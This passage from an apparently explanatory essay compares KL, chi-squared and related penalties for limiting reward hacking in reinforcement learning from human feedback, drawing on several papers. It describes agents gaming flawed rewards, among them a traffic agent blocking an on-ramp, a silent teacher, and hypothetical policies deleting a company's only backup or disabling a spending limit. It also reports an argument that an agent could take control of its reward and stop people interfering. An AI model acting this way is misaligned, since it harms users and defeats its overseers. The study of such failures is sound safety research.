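The KL method fails to improve with more data, but the losses are small. With n = 10,000, always giving the safe answer earns 0.27 on average. The failure also depends on using one β for both prompts. On the second prompt alone, which Huang and colleagues use as their main illustration, setting β = 1/ln n reduces the KL method's shortfall to about 1/√n. A designer who could set β separately for each prompt would therefore avoid most of the problem. The mixed penalty does well here without separate settings.

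### A summarisation test

Huang and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with those in the dataset, and the table shows how often it preferred the model's:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
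| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With a weak penalty or long training, DPO collapsed while χPO mostly held up. At the usual setting for DPO, a single pass with β = 0.05, the difference was well within the margin of error. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen β, but not that it produces a better policy than well-tuned DPO. χPO held up better partly because it adds a second penalty to DPO's, so the same β restrains it more. The researchers also tuned two extra settings for χPO that DPO doesn't have.

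One of those settings weakened the chi-squared term. The density ratio of a whole text is the product of the ratios of its tokens, so it can become very large. If training makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the text's ratio is about 17,000, while its logarithm, which the KL penalty uses, is only 9.8. Huang and colleagues found that such ratios could make training unstable. In all but one of the six settings, they apparently used the fourth root of the ratio, which would be about 11 in this example. The results therefore mostly support a penalty between KL and chi-squared.

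### Measuring distance by where a policy goes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a chi-squared penalty by a different route. They assume only that proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Using Cauchy–Schwarz, they prove that a policy improves on the reference policy if its gain in proxy reward exceeds

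σ_r · √(1 − ρ²) · D,

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. If the errors are independent of the true reward, ρ² is the shrinkage factor λ and σ_r√(1 − ρ²) is simply the standard deviation of the noise. The rule then subtracts the largest possible overestimate, εD, from the proxy reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the distance D compares. For an agent that acts over many steps, developers usually penalise differences in the actions it chooses in each situation. They instead compare how often the agent's policy and the reference policy visit each situation, or each combination of situation and action. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising action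 differences alone, whether with KL, chi-squared or a similar measure, cannot guarantee an improvement in general.

They tested the penalties in five environments with flawed rewards:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed. An unpenalised agent parked a car on a motorway on-ramp so that traffic on the main road could flow freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
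- In diabetes treatment, it put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes it was supposed to water looked wet.
- In language-model training, the proxy was a small reward model and a much larger one stood in for the true reward.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands:

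| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

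Every penalty prevented the collapse. In the pandemic and diabetes environments, nearly all the further improvement came from comparing visits instead of actions, and KL had a better median than chi-squared in the pandemic environment. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a large difference only in the grid world. For a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, comparing visits is the same as comparing actions, so switching from actions to visits has no effect. The chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results for the language model. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its win rate against the reference policy ranged from 52% to 54% across the five runs, compared with 12% to 54% for KL.

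The best penalty strengths were lower than the theory implies. In the traffic and pandemic environments, the best weight on D was 0.2 times the standard deviation of the proxy reward, a value the formula gives only when the correlation is 0.98. The formula is designed for the worst case, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some problems it rules out every improvement even though a better policy exists.

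A later paper makes the bound less pessimistic. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Let z be the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

ρz − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D² − z²).

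With independent errors, the first term is the proxy gain multiplied by λ, as in shrinkage. The second term penalises only the part of the policy's movement that the score doesn't explain. This penalty is zero for the linear policy described earlier, so that policy's true gain is exactly λ times its proxy gain. The penalty's weight relative to the first term is √(1 − ρ²)/ρ. With independent errors this equals σ/τ, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier one across their test environments.

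### Learning from fewer samples

Recent theory supports the KL penalty. Andrew Liu's *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a greedy method that estimates from samples how an environment responds, then optimises the KL-penalised objective as if the estimates were exact, with no added precautions against overestimation. To come within δ of the objective's best value, the method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(βδ) when δ is smaller than β, compared with 1/δ² for learning without a penalty. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this reduces the number of samples by a factor of 100. Liu proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors over a wide range of accuracies, and cites similar results from 2025 and 2026 for problems with a single choice.

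The saving follows from the earlier formula for J, in which a policy's loss is β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. If the errors in the scores have a small variance v, they shift the log odds between outputs by amounts with a variance of order v/β². The KL divergence is then about v/(2β²) and the loss about v/(2β). Since v falls as 1/n, so does the loss. Without a penalty, the loss can be proportional to the size of the errors, which falls only as 1/√n.

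These results don't conflict with Huang and colleagues' example, because they measure loss on the penalised objective, not loss of true reward. On the first prompt in that example, the scores are exact, so the KL-penalised policy has no loss on the penalised objective. But with n = 10,000 and the β that is best overall, it earns about 0.016 less true reward on that prompt than a policy that always gives the safe answer.

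The difference is clearest when β is large. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy is always within 1/(8β) of the best penalised value. At β = 10, it is within 0.0125 of the optimum before any training. To get within δ of the best unpenalised reward, the designer has to reduce β roughly in proportion to δ, and Liu notes that the rate is then 1/δ² again.

The faster rate benefits a designer who has an independent reason to stay near the reference policy, because she then wants to maximise the penalised objective with β = β₀. But she still needs data on the right outputs. Liu's method samples every action equally often and is given the rewards in advance, so noisy scores for rare outputs never arise. Liu's comparison includes a 2026 result for learning from a fixed dataset, which keeps the 1/δ rate but requires more samples as the dataset's coverage of the best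 policy gets worse.

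## How much depends on the reference policy?

Every penalty considered so far measures distance from the reference policy, so the protection it gives depends on what that policy would do. Shrinkage depends similarly on its prior. If an analyst makes the prior too vague by setting τ² too high, λ is close to 1 and shrinkage barely reduces an overestimate. A reference policy that gives too much probability to something harmful weakens the penalty's protection in a comparable way.

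### The price of a rare action

Suppose an agent can delete a company's only backup, and the reference policy does so one time in a million. A policy that always deletes the backup has a KL divergence of ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 from the reference, so its penalty is 13.8β. The penalty would be the same for deleting a worthless test file if the reference policy did that equally rarely, because the formula contains no measure of harm. If the action were a thousand times rarer, the penalty would rise by only 6.9β.

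Suppose the proxy reward also omits the harm, and deleting the backup scores 1 point more than any other action. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of deletion by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability from one in a million to 2.2%. If the true loss from deletion is 1,000 points, the expected loss rises from 0.001 under the reference policy to about 22, while the expected proxy score rises by 0.02. At β = 0.05, the policy deletes the backup 99.8% of the time.

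The designer could keep the probability down to one in 10,000 by raising β to 0.22, but this would more than halve the influence of every other difference in reward. She could instead keep β at 0.1 and find a reference policy that deletes the backup only 4.5 times in a billion. This wouldn't restrict the rest of training, but such a low probability would be hard to check. A million samples without a deletion would show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability is below about three in a million.

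An agent that acts over many steps incurs the penalty for a rare action once but may receive the reward many times. Suppose an agent has 10,000 steps left and can earn an extra 0.01 per step by disabling a spending limit, which the reference policy does once in a million times. The total gain is 100, while the penalty at β = 1 is 13.8, provided that the agent then behaves as the reference policy would with the limit disabled. A longer task increases the gain but not the penalty.

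### Imitating a trusted person

If the reference policy never took a harmful action, the KL penalty for taking it would be infinite. A careful person might never take it, but the designer's reference policy has to be a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that replacing the person with an imitator can remove most of the protection.

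Training an imitator makes the divergence of the person from the imitator small. This divergence is an average over what the person does, so it hardly reflects how likely the imitator is to do things the person never does. Suppose the person never takes some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The person's divergence from the imitator is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

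In an unfamiliar situation, a good Bayesian imitator should assign some probability to such actions, because it has no evidence that the person would avoid them. Cohen and colleagues study this problem using Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

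For any hypothesis about how the person behaves and any event E that has never happened, another program makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. Past data can't favour the original hypothesis over this program, because their predictions have been identical so far. The program needs extra code only to describe E, the reward, a reward target and a search for a policy that reaches it. If that takes Δ extra bits, the imitator still assigns programs of this kind a total probability of at least 2^(−Δ).

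An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2 from then on, or about 21 nats for Δ = 30. The theorem holds even if the person would never behave this way. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extraordinarily slow. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

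The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. These policies are dangerous only if earning nearly the maximum reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, since an agent could secure its reward permanently by taking control of it and stopping people from interfering. They acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic learning algorithm, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how much probability a real language model assigns to harmful actions.

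Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 1%, a policy can move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, however rare that action is under the reference policy. A KL penalty would at least rule out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the person it imitates.

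### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether an agent could exploit a real language model in this way. Mixtral, an open model, played a student and also served as the reference policy for an agent they trained to play the teacher. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. When they used an ordinary penalty per token, the agent either ignored it after finding a high-scoring strategy or never learned because the penalty was too strong. They therefore limited the total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens.

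The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns. Once the conversation had gone quiet, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added very little. With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent.

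GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%. In longer conversations with the same total limit, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. A divergence of 10 nats over 256 tokens can seem harmless because it is only 0.04 nats per token.

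Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to always produce something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. With such a poor reward, a policy kept close to real teachers might also have taught worse than those teachers. The experiment shows that a simple, unwanted behaviour can require only a small KL divergence but, as they acknowledge, not that reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem's argument requires.

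### A more cautious imitator

As an alternative, they propose a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis about the person. Suppose two hypotheses about a driver are equally credible in a new situation:

| | Brake | Swerve | Accelerate | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
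| Bayesian average | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Lowest probability | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

A policy that always accelerates has a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0, from the Bayesian average. Its divergence from the cautious imitator is infinite, because the imitator gives accelerating zero probability. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the average gives it. These probabilities add up to only 80%, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

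If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. The designer can make the true hypothesis very likely to be included by counting more hypotheses as plausible, but the imitator then asks for help more often. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that these requests become rare over time.

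This resembles worst-case scoring with several reward models, but it applies the pessimism to the reference policy. It would catch only actions the person avoids, so it would not correct a reward model's high scores for things the person often does. The exact method also can't be computed, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that a group of models might be a first step, but are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is good reason to think the group covers all the important possibilities.

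*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that can use existing models. It draws an output from one of several models at random, then accepts or rejects it based on the probabilities that all the models assign to it. If it accepts nothing after a set number of attempts, it gives no answer. It aims to be about as safe as the safest few models in the group, without having to identify them. Stricter settings make it safer but lead to more refusals.

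In an online discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, one reader doubted that imitation is the weak point, because a system that can work out what deserves reward in a new situation can probably also work out what normal behaviour would be there. Another replied that rewards may generalise to new situations better than behaviour does. A person can recognise that a cure for malaria is good even if she would never have taken some of the steps toward it. This is also an objection to the cautious imitator, which would block those steps or ask for help with them. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit an AI system's ability to exceed human performance.

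A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which a small change completely changes a model's classification. The reader suggested comparing a policy with its reference at several scales, for example by also checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal. A summary in which the teacher never spoke would look odd even if each silent turn was predictable from the one before.

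### Imitators that are too certain

A reference policy can also be overconfident where it has no data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that learn with a KL penalty toward a model of an expert. The model was a neural network that predicted a normal distribution over movements. Its predicted variance fell almost to zero away from the situations in the expert's demonstrations, even though its predictions there were poor.

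If the trained policy's average movement differs from the reference's by d, and the reference has standard deviation s, the difference adds d²/(2s²) to the KL divergence. When d = 0.5, the added term is 0.5 if s = 0.5, but 50 if s = 0.05. The penalty therefore pulled the robot strongly toward movements that were little better than guesses, which made training slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The robots then learned much better than they did with leading existing methods.

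This remedy seems to contradict Cohen and colleagues, who argue that a reference policy's uncertainty leaves room for harmful behaviour, but the two cases differ in their rewards. Rudner and colleagues' robots had rewards that measured the intended task, so an uncertain reference policy left them free to improve. If the reward is flawed, the same freedom lets the policy exploit the reward's errors. When a designer distrusts the reward in unfamiliar situations, a reference policy that guesses confidently there is a poor choice, and so is one that is very uncertain. This is why the cautious imitator asks for help.

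### Resetting the reference

Some developers replace the reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run on a 32-billion-parameter model that used a penalty of β = 0.001 and made the current policy the new reference every 400 steps. When long training runs became unstable, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) replaced the reference policy and reset the optimiser's internal state, which restored stability. In some of these runs, progress had stopped and the KL divergence had suddenly risen. In another, scores on programming problems had dropped sharply.

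As with the earlier penalty toward the previous policy, the effect builds up over rounds. If every round reaches its optimum, the result after k rounds is the tilted policy for the original reference with penalty strength β/k.

Resetting the reference policy therefore removes the large penalty on a rare action. Suppose deleting the backup scores 0.5 points more than anything else, and β is 0.1. Each round multiplies the odds of deletion by e⁵, or 148. Its probability rises from one in a million to 0.015% after one round, 2.2% after two and 77% after three. By the start of the third round, the penalty for always deleting the backup has fallen from 13.8β to 3.8β, because the new reference policy already deletes it 2.2% of the time.

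*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) changes the reference more gradually, by using a moving average of the policy's past weights. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that such averaging only slows the build-up. It warns that without a separate penalty toward the original reference, repeated updates make the policy more likely to exploit errors in the reward.

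Given this theory, we would expect resets to be no better than a smaller β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found otherwise. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to supply the true reward. The table shows how often that model preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset:

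| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, they checked whether a smaller β could explain the gain, but none of the fixed penalties they tried matched the resets. A run with resets at β = 0.3 reached about the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps as a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, but a much higher true reward. They also kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/k in round k, so that each round had the same optimum as with resets. This schedule clearly improved on a constant β but fell short of the resets.

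Since the optimum is the same, the difference must come from how training approaches it. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead training toward flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the proxy reward. If nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, so a policy on a sharp peak is more likely to be exploiting an error. In their runs, the slope of the objective rose after each reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. The sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error on the policy's own outputs fell with it. The next round began where the reward model was more accurate, and the new reference kept the policy near that region, which a smaller β toward the original reference would not do.

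The measurements fit this explanation, but the supporting theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the reward can be wrong even in a region where it is flat. For example, if a reward model overrates every flattering answer by the same amount, the error creates no sharp peak for the policy to avoid.

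Resets did not help everywhere. On a general instruction-following task, resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% in three full runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each using a newly trained reward model. An ordinary KL penalty scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. Resets did best with the most accurate reward model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, resets scored 49.2% and the ordinary penalty 52.8%. A method that directly penalises steep slopes instead of using a KL penalty reached 59.2%, which supports the idea that flatness matters.

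The same researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems with two kinds of grader. With a small language model as the judge, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a KL penalty but rose to 55.5% with one. With a program that checked the answers, accuracy was 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. The reference policy was equally good in both cases, but staying near it helped only when the grader made errors that the model could exploit.

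### Using several references

A designer who doesn't fully trust any one reference policy can penalise divergence from several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact optimum. If the policies π₁, …, πₘ have weights α₁, …, αₘ that add up to 1, the penalty is

β · Σ αᵢ · KL(π‖πᵢ).

Each divergence contains −ln πᵢ(y), so the weighted sum contains the logarithm of π₁(y)^α₁ · … · πₘ(y)^αₘ, which is a weighted geometric mean. The optimum is therefore the usual tilted policy with this mean as the reference, rescaled to add up to 1. An earlier approximation from 2024 led to a weighted harmonic mean instead.

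The choice of mean matters most when the references disagree about a rare action. Suppose one gives it a probability of 1% and the other one in a million, and they have equal weights. If they otherwise agree closely, these are the combined probabilities and the penalties for always taking the action:

| Method of combining | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.5% | 5.3β |
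| Geometric mean | 0.01% | 9.2β |
| Harmonic mean | 0.0002% | 13.1β |
| Lowest probability | 0.0001% | 13.8β |

The geometric mean is a compromise between averaging the references and using the more cautious one. If any reference with a positive weight never takes an action, the combined policy never takes it either. This protects against a fault in one reference but not against faults they share, and models trained on similar text may share many. The geometric mean can also rule out a good action that only one reference has learned.

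The same formula suggests a way to combine resets with a permanent anchor. Suppose a designer penalises divergence from the latest reset with strength β₁ and from the original reference with strength β₂. If each round reaches its optimum, repeated resets bring the policy ever closer to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β₂),

rescaled to add up to 1. The value of β₁ affects how quickly the policy gets there but not where it ends up, so the effective penalty can't fall below β₂ however many resets there are. Whether this would keep the higher true reward that Ackermann and colleagues found is an open question, because their gains came from the path that training took.
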